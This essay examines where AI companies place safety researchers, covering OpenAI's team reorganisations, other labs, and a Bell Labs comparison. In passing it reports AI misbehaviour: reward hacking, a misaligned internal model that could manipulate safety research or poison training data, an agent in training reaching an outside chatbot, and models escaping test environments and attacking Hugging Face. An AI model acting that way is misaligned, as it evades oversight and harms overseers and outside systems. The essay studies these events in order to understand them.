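# Should AI Safety Research Sit in a Central Team or Inside Product Groups?

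## The kinds of safety work and the places it can sit

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Much of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. These companies can put safety researchers in a central team, which serves the whole company and reports to its top management, or in the product groups, which build and ship what customers use. Top management judges product groups by release dates, usage or revenue. A safety researcher who works in the group that builds a system, under that group's manager, is called an embedded researcher.

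When managers choose between a central safety team and researchers inside product groups, they also decide which projects survive a deadline and whether someone who finds a problem can delay a release. But the choice between "central" and "embedded" is too coarse, because safety work includes several jobs, done at different stages of a model's development, and a company has more than two places to put them.

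### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a model as a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

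The work starts with pre-training, in which the company trains the network to predict text across an enormous dataset. The network learns language, facts and some ability to reason, but no settled way of behaving. Safety staff can already contribute at this stage, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the data.

In post-training, the next stage, the company trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The model learns to act as an assistant, or as an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same experts find that earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. So the people who make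 a model more capable and the people who make it safer now work on many of the same training runs, which affects the question of who should manage them.

Next, employees use the model before the public can. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define internally deployed models by the "privileged tasks" they do, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They warn that a misaligned model doing these tasks could manipulate safety research or poison the training data of its successors. A safety team that first examines a model just before release is too late to prevent this.

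OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how the protections change between stages. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors them. Before staff use a model for daily work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation. After release, when the model has far more users and some will try to make it do harm, investigators also search across accounts for signs of misuse.

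### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research tries to work out what is going on inside a model. Much of both is long-horizon research, meaning that nobody expects to use the results for several product cycles. For example, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, according to the technology news site TNW in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The team's researchers asked, for instance, whether a weak model could usefully supervise a stronger one, a question no product in 2023 depended on. The weak model was a stand-in for people supervising a system that outperforms them.

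Alignment training of the next model is much closer to a deadline. It means applying and improving known methods while a particular model is in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes extending such methods across more of the training process. Staff were improving the reward models, which score behaviour during reinforcement learning, to better detect and discourage unsafe actions. They were also training models to be more honest about what they had done, and trying to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was for. People doing this work need the training code and the run's results as they come in. They also need a way to tell whether the training succeeded. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which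 testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help in causing large-scale harm. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unreported flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a Critical rating means that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk while the model is still in development, regardless of release plans. Preliminary evidence had already disrupted work in August, when a significant number of Astra workloads stood idle until staff could move them to more secure systems. Because an evaluator's findings can delay colleagues' work,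 it matters a great deal who manages the evaluator.

Safeguards work means building and running filters, monitors and access rules around a deployed model. At OpenAI, it includes classifiers that try to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also includes two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, that offer stronger capabilities only to users the company has vetted. Staff who run these systems deal with live traffic, false alarms and customer complaints about them, so they have the most to gain from working close to a product.

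The kinds of safety work overlap. OpenAI's monitoring of training runs now begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every piece of a word) it produces. Such detectors grew out of interpretability research, so a company that puts its interpretability researchers and its monitoring engineers in separate parts of the organization needs a way to share findings between them.

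### Where a company can put the work

Five placements recur, and large companies combine them:

- A central team serves every group and answers to top management. Its manager has no product to ship and no model to train.
- The model-development organisation is the research unit that trains the company's main models. Safety researchers there can work on a model long before release, beside the people who run the training. They share senior managers with them too.
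- A product group gives safety researchers a view of customers and real use, under a manager who has a launch date.
- In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a small central team (the hub) sets standards and each product group has linked staff (the spokes). The name leaves open who decides the spokes' pay and promotion. If the product head does, they are embedded researchers who attend a central meeting. If the hub does, they are central staff with a desk elsewhere.
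- A body outside management can be a committee of the board, an outside evaluator or a public authority. It has whatever access the company grants or the law compels.

OpenAI uses bodies of the last kind. A safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's decisions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards on site. "Embedded" in that title refers to where the assessors work. They are not embedded researchers in the sense above, because OpenAI's managers do not employ them.

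News reports often treat moving safety work into research as moving it into product. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and handed its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described the people making the decisions as "inside the teams shipping the product". OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. If that is accurate, these people worked in research and reported to a safety manager, not to the head of a product group.

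The difference matters because product and research managers face different pressures. A product manager worries about a launch and revenue, while a research manager worries about the next training run and how the model will compare with a rival's. Moving safety staff into research shields them from product pressures but exposes them to research pressures, which are also strong. OpenAI wrote that tighter security in its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

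### Five settings

A placement on an organisation chart is really a bundle of settings, and a company can adjust each of them separately.

| Setting | Central version | Embedded version |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the team | A head of safety who answers to top management | The head of the group that builds the model or product |
| Who funds it | A company-wide budget, including computing power | The group's own budget |
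| Who sets its agenda | The team itself, or a company-wide standard | The group's plan for its next model or release |
| What it can see | Some of what every group does | Nearly everything that one group does |
| What it can stop | Any model, at a formal checkpoint | Whatever it can persuade its own manager to stop |

Management works through the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's goals, pay and promotion. It is hard to infer from a job title. In July 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, OpenAI's interim head of safety systems reported to a vice president who was also head of alignment. It would be accurate to describe the safety teams either as having their own head or as sitting inside research.

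Safety budgets have to cover computing power as much as salaries. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If that came out of a product group's own budget, its manager would have an ongoing reason to monitor less. A central team with a guaranteed budget may still lose control of its agenda by spending its year on requests from product groups, in which case it does the work of an embedded team from outside those groups.

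Researchers don't have to work for a company to see inside its systems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. During those weeks he could see almost as much as an insider, while still reporting to a manager outside Anthropic.

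The power to stop a model usually takes the form of a release gate, a decision point that a model must pass before wider use. Many gates depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds these thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A gate can come well before public release. OpenAI conducts a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

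The people who conduct a safety review do not necessarily decide its outcome. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision.

Detecting a problem and stopping it can also be separate in practice. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the job stopped. OpenAI's November document describes a central control that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the shared computing system, so it works whether or not a researcher has written a stop function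 into the program. Researchers can therefore stay in their own groups even though the means of stopping their jobs is central.

### What each side wants

Two reasons to keep safety researchers separate from product groups are time and independence. Long-term research has nothing to show at the next launch, and a manager short of staff will be tempted to borrow the people doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. Checkers are independent when the group they check doesn't control their management, budget or choice of methods. This independence is supposed to help them resist that pressure. It also protects against capture, in which checkers gradually take on the goals and assumptions of the people they check.

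The case for placing safety researchers close to product teams is about relevance and daily access. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations about how designers and engineers build AI products together. In conventional software companies, designers write a specification and engineers build to it, and neither has to know the other's details. This worked badly with AI because each side was hiding details that the other needed. The successful teams instead passed rough, low-level information back and forth. The study wasn't about safety researchers, so it supports embedding them only by analogy, but the analogy is close because someone who has to judge how a model will behave needs the sort of detail that a finished specification leaves out.

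Supporters of each arrangement say it gives safety teams more influence. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to TNW, critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. TNW also describes the opposite worry, that a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on.

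The influence Chen describes comes early, while a design is still easy to change, and depends mostly on what safety staff can see and whom they talk to every day. The critics are concerned with the end, when the model is ready and someone has to say no. At that point, the reporting line and the gate matter more. A company could in principle give the same researchers both kinds of influence by seating them beside the training team but having them report to a manager outside it.

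## How AI companies have placed their safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly since 2023. Many of the people involved have described the changes in interviews, resignation letters or court, so OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company deciding where safety researchers should sit, though some of the facts are disputed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have faced the same decision with less publicity.

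### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control artificial superintelligence. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes such superintelligence as autonomous systems more capable than all of humanity together. OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with researcher Jan Leike. The team appeared well protected because one of its leaders was in top management, it had no product to ship, and OpenAI had publicly pledged computing power to it.

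OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted the last two words in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike's complaint was about the priorities of the whole company, which had not changed while he was running a separate safety team, so it is not an argument for having one.

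Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that could do most economically valuable work. He said only about 16 remained by August. These figures come from one critic, who did not claim to know why everyone had resigned. Goldman names eight people who left, besides the two leaders. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it did not address the number.

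Some of the researchers who stayed joined other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects, so part of the research continued after the team ended. But Kokotajlo said that people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority believes and what the company's incentives reward. If he is right, safety staff are at risk of capture wherever they sit, because they absorb the assumptions of the whole company as well as those of the group they work alongside.

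Not everyone who left was protesting. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident OpenAI would thrive without him (Fortune, 2024). Within about six months he had left Anthropic for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

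### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified about it at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It worried especially that a few companies might come to control a disproportionate share of AI capability. That concern is about the world outside the company, and a product group probably would not have wanted to fund work on it.

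The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI and announced that the company was disbanding the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not say where the others were going. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Kokotajlo had also complained of a "chilling effect" on research about risk and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over publication.

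Campbell testified that when OpenAI redistributed the team, it gave members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. Musk's lawyers had called her to support their case that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and her dates do not fit other accounts. She recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close too, months after OpenAI had dissolved it. Her account of her job search does not depend on those dates, however, and it is a useful check on announcements that a team's staff have moved elsewhere, because staff can move without their research continuing.

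OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024. TNW and Gizmodo probably overstate its importance by presenting it as the successor to Superalignment. It had only seven employees, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI described the aim more technically, as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). By February 2026 the company had moved all seven people to other roles and given their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". Achiam resigned that July.

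Seven people were a small part of OpenAI's safety staff. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who became chair of the board's safety and security committee in 2024, put the total at about 200. The Verge, covering the Musk case in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, listed the groups Kolter described:

- safety systems, which builds guardrails and runs evaluations
- preparedness, which works on the company's framework for severe risks
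- alignment, which helps to train the models
- model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave
- several teams that conduct investigations

Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. His figure of 200 is not comparable to Kokotajlo's 16, because Kolter included people who look after current products. OpenAI may well have had more safety staff in 2026 than in 2024, but fewer people working on questions far from any release.

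### Preparedness before the dispute

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in late 2023, and the team's leadership changed often. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a team building health-care applications. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

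An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had brought all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group, and its leadership was to rotate every year. The spokesperson said several teams shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI therefore had both a central committee and staff spread across teams more than a year before newspapers reported a break-up.

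One former employee complained to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed". This person could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. The complaint may date from before the company spread out its safety work. But spreading the work further would tend to make promises even harder to track, unless someone keeps a list of them and who is responsible for each.

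### The merger of July 2026

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff in July 2026, just after a reorganisation, that he was leaving. Citing a memo from chief research officer Mark Chen, Wired's Maxwell Zeff reported that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Her title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in AI Datum Point, a personal newsletter critical of the change. If so, the next two managers above Jain were also responsible for research. TNW counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

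Chen argued in his memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened, and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development", which would give it the earlier and more direct role in decisions that he wanted.

A safety team that is separate from the model developers has to learn about each new model from outside, and it spends more of its time catching up if new models come more often. A manager in charge of both teams can include safety staff in planning a training run and quickly decide who does what.

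Chen cites shorter release cycles as a reason to integrate the research and safety teams, but critics see them as a reason to keep the teams separate. Shorter cycles leave less time for review, so reviewers will more often have to ask for a delay. When research and safety have separate heads, a disagreement about a delay has to go to someone senior to both. A joint head can settle it alone, perhaps well, but fewer people will learn of the disagreement.

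The reorganisation coincided with the launch of GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's best model for long coding tasks. OpenAI reported that the model showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models. The reorganisation can't explain this, since OpenAI had already trained the model by then. Gizmodo's generous reading of the change was that the industry is immature and the points at which a model needs a safety check may keep moving. It also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

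### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take that job in February and held it for about five months.

The Financial Times reported in August that the team had been broken up at the end of July, a report OpenAI disputes. The timing attracted attention because, weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open-source AI. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the restructuring by saying that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

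In its denial, OpenAI said that Jain managed all the risk leads and called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". Engadget apologised for its own version of the story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and wrote that the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW, which had repeated the report and then added the denial, observed that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for particular risks.

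The two accounts are mostly compatible. In both, different people are in charge of different risks, and Scandinaro has a different job, which according to TNW is studying what happens when AI systems improve themselves. The accounts disagree on whether the remaining people still make up a team. If OpenAI's April 2025 statement was accurate, preparedness work was already spread across several groups, and the July 2026 change mainly eliminated a position.

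But the head of preparedness post mattered. TNW argued that under the old arrangement, regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team responsible for judging catastrophic risk. Jain could be the person they point to now, since all the risk leads report to her, but she also runs the rest of the safety work, while the head of preparedness dealt only with severe risks.

OpenAI's two explanations for the change are in tension. Brockman spoke of integration, which suggests the same amount of safety work in better places. The company also called the change "streamlining" ahead of its stock-market listing, and streamlining normally means doing less. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. TNW found that nobody appeared to have lost a job, which favours Brockman's explanation. However, CTech repeated an unnamed source's description of "a bubbling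 sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough, which favours the streamlining explanation.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, days after the reported break-up, and did not say who made the decision. Still, the slowdown shows that OpenAI could restrain a model under the new arrangement, at least when the evidence was as strong as it was for Astra.

### OpenAI in the autumn of 2026

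Departures from OpenAI continued. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year, and Agarwal, the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group, who had left in July. It also cited a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of "a messy reorganization". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

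The most detailed criticism came from David Robinson, who resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails, and that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour expected of a nuclear power plant. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported his view that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

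In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), Robinson blamed a "broken" culture rather than a missing rule. His account challenges the idea that reorganising safety teams would solve the problem. His job was tied to launches, where supporters of integration want safety staff to be, and he concluded that the pace of those launches was the problem. Leike, who had worked far from any launch, reached much the same conclusion.

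### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, which has continued to recruit from OpenAI. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a team with much the same agenda as Superalignment. He reportedly answered to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then chief science officer. Leike, OpenAI's best-known critic, thus accepted a reporting line through a research executive, the arrangement that critics objected to when OpenAI adopted it two years later. He may have trusted Anthropic's leaders more than OpenAI's, which would have made the reporting line less worrying to him.

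Anthropic has lost safety leaders too. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research team, resigned on February 9, 2026. He warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma did not say why he was leaving, though Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) took the letter as a sign of tension between safety researchers and executives eager for revenue. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, said she left because of the company's plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

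CTech noted that by August 2026 there were also reports of models from Anthropic and Meta escaping from controlled environments. These companies organise safety work differently, so it would be rash to blame the reported escapes on any one company's approach.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers work in the same laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. In August 2024 its AI Safety and Alignment organisation, led by Anca Dragan, included both a team for the long-term risks of AGI and a team that did safety training for the current Gemini models. The AGI team worked on interpretability, supervising very capable systems, and evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. Dragan was therefore responsible both for work that might become useful in ten years and for work due at the next release. This arrangement makes it easy to share findings between the teams, but also to move researchers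 off the long-term team when a release is late.

Safety documents could come out late even when safety teams worked close to the model builders. In April 2025, Obsolete noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model available, without a safety report. Fortune had reported that this broke voluntary commitments Google had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

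### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta, both large product companies, made their best-known cuts to safety teams in 2023, when they were hurrying to add generative AI to their products.

Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, during a company-wide reduction of about 10,000 jobs. The team had around 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. At the time, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the company wanted more of the team's work to happen inside the product teams, and that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. After the layoffs, Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and works with a network of contacts in the product groups.

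Former members of the team objected that the central office's principles were too general for product designers to use, and said their own job had been to show how a principle applied to a particular design. If they were right, Microsoft cut the people who helped designers apply its standards while keeping the people who wrote them. In May 2023 the company still counted nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, a little over a third of them full time, but whether they could give designers the same help depended on how much time their product managers allowed them.

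Meta went further towards embedding in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team. It sent most of the members to the group building generative AI products and others to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, and that the move would help it scale that work. After such a move, a person's new manager decides how to divide their time between responsibility work and product features.

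### What happened alongside the reorganisations

Too much else was happening to draw conclusions about structure from how the models behaved after these changes. TNW cited Business Insider's count of 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including the heads of revenue and applications, whose jobs were not in safety. Axios' sources described the departures as strategy before a stock-market listing and as a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. The public record does not show whether Heidecke and Bakalar left over safety or as part of the general turnover.

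Each of OpenAI's named teams ended at about the time its leader left or changed jobs, but outsiders cannot tell which event led to the other. A team may collapse after its leader leaves because nobody else can win resources for it, or a leader may resign after learning that the company is about to close the team. Superalignment suggests that a team built around one or two senior people is fragile in either case.

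The evidence is also lopsided. Reporters hear much more about resignations than about safety researchers who changed a model's design while working alongside engineers. Former employees and companies both have their own reasons for what they say. To judge a reorganisation, an outsider would need to know how much computing power and staff time each kind of safety work had before and after it, and how often a safety objection changed a release. OpenAI's announcements about its teams have given names and reporting lines, but little of this information.

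The table lists the arrangements with their dates. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are from 2023 and 2024, and all three companies may have reorganized since.

| Company and team | Placement | Reporting line | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Separate long-term research team | Led by the chief scientist, Sutskever, with Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Separate research and advisory team | Led by Brundage | Until October 2024 |
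| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Separate team of seven | Led by Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Named team, with its work shared among several groups by April 2025 | Own head until July 2026, then risk leads under Jain | From late 2023; OpenAI says it still exists |
| OpenAI, safety systems | Inside the research organisation | Jain to Glaese, and Glaese to Chen | From July 2026 |
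| Anthropic, alignment team | Inside the research organisation | Leike to the chief science officer, Kaplan | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, AI Safety and Alignment | Inside the laboratory that builds Gemini | Led by Dragan | August 2024 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Team that helped product designers apply company principles | Laid off; the central Office of Responsible AI remained | March 2023 |
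| Meta, Responsible AI | Central team, moved mostly into generative AI products | Managers of the receiving groups | November 2023 |

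## Protecting long projects: Bell Labs and the data on central research

Few AI safety teams have lasted long enough to show what happens to a project that needs ten years, but other industries have a longer record. Large companies have debated since the early twentieth century whether research should belong to head office or to product divisions, and economists have compared the results of both arrangements across hundreds of firms.

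### Why product groups leave some projects unfunded

In a hypothetical company with five product groups, a research project would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each group. The total value would be $20 million, so the company would gain $10 million by funding it. A group that paid for it alone would spend $10 million and get back only $4 million. If each group controls its own budget and considers only its own results, none will fund the project, and the company will miss the gain.

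The groups could share the cost, with each paying 2 for a benefit of 4. But any one of them does better by staying out, because if the other four pay 2.5 each, the project goes ahead and the fifth group gets its 4 for free. So every manager has a reason to say the project is of little use to their own group, and top management, which knows less about each product, has trouble proving otherwise. The groups that benefit could instead compensate the group that does the work, but Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) note in *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation* that firms find such payments notoriously hard to arrange.

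Much alignment research would help many product groups, but no single group would benefit enough to pay for all of it. For example, a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying about what it has done would help the groups that sell a coding agent, a search tool, or any other product that runs on the same model.

Delay makes the problem worse, because a manager who expects to change jobs in two years gains nothing from a result that arrives in six, even if it would be worth several times what the manager's own group spent on it.

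Paying for the project centrally is not enough, because a product group can still take its people. Suppose one group borrows the researchers for two months to finish a launch, which is worth an extra 3 to that group. The interruption cuts the value of the project by 4, or 0.8 for each of the five groups. The borrowing group gains 2.2 overall, the other four lose 3.2 between them, and the company is worse off by 1. Each loan looks sensible to the manager who asks for it, so a project can lose most of its staff without anyone deciding to end it. Protecting the project therefore requires control over people's time as well as a budget.

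By the same arithmetic, some work needs no protection. If a filter for a medical chatbot costs 10 and is worth 14 to the group that sells the chatbot, that group will pay for it, and its manager is the best person to decide what the filter should catch.

Some safety work costs even the company as a whole more than it saves. A project might cost 10, save the company 8 and save the public 30. A central budget does not help, since top management has the same reason to refuse as a product manager. Work on the AGI Readiness team's worry about a few companies controlling most AI capability probably belongs in this class. Such work depends on a company that accepts a loss for the public's sake, or on money from governments and charities.

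### How Bell Labs worked

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the research and development arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. AT&T owned the labs jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing company. Local operating companies in the AT&T group connected calls and billed customers.

These operating companies were in the same position as the five product groups. A better amplifier would help all of them, but none would have paid to invent one. AT&T solved this problem with something close to a tax. Each operating company had to pay it a regular fee for shared services, and part of that fee went to research. Regulators generally let the companies recover the fee through telephone charges. Western Electric paid separately for the design of the specific equipment it would make. Because AT&T had a monopoly, no rival could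 undercut it by skipping the research. AT&T also expected to own the same network decades later, so slow results were still worth having.

Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and later president, did more than anyone to shape Bell Labs. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025) quotes Jon Gertner's history, *The Idea Factory* (2012), on how Kelly hired the best researchers he could find and then left them alone. In Gertner's view, Kelly did so because most attempts to make something truly new fail. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, many early recruits, including Kelly, had studied under the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Robert Millikan and Albert Michelson. Researchers of that calibre could have had university posts, so AT&T had to offer them similar freedom.

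Kelly described the system in a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London and called Bell Labs an institute of creative technology. He divided the technical work into three parts. Research and fundamental development produced new knowledge. Systems engineering worked out which of that knowledge the telephone network could use, and at what cost. Specific development and design turned the selected ideas into equipment that Western Electric could manufacture. When a research result looked usable, other people took it over, and the researchers went back to research.

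Bell Labs protected researchers from deadlines without cutting them off from the business. Research and development staff shared buildings at Murray Hill, New Jersey, where Gertner says long corridors made it hard to get to lunch without meeting somebody from another field. Bell Labs also posted development engineers at Western Electric's factories, where they could see what went wrong when people tried to build their designs.

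Kelly also pressed the telephone companies to use the laboratory's results without waiting to be asked. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Kelly (2024) quotes Frederick Kappel, a former chairman of AT&T, who remembered him as "always and forever pushing the operating management" to adopt new things, and getting into heated arguments over it. With a less forceful president, a central laboratory might have produced the same research but had less of it adopted.

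### The transistor

In the 1930s, telephone exchanges connected calls with mechanical relays, which were slow and wore out. Long-distance lines relied on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which ran hot and failed. Kelly told William Shockley, a physicist who joined Bell Labs in 1936, that he wanted an electronic replacement, but neither of them knew what it would be made of. After the Second World War, Kelly set up a group of physicists, chemists and a circuit expert to study the physics of solids. In December 1947, two of its members, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, made the first transistor, using a piece of germanium to amplify a signal.

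Jack Morton, a development engineer, then took over the work and led a team that turned a delicate laboratory device into something a factory could make. Western Electric began producing transistors at Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 1951. AT&T's first large electronic exchange went into service in 1965, almost thirty years after Kelly had told Shockley what he wanted, and a division with annual targets would have given up long before then.

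Research managers did not always choose well. Gordon Teal, a chemist at Bell Labs, wanted to grow large single crystals of germanium, but Shockley at first thought them unnecessary. Morton, who worked in development, found support for Teal, and the crystals proved essential for making transistors that behaved alike. If development had been in another company or another city, Teal might have had nobody else to ask.

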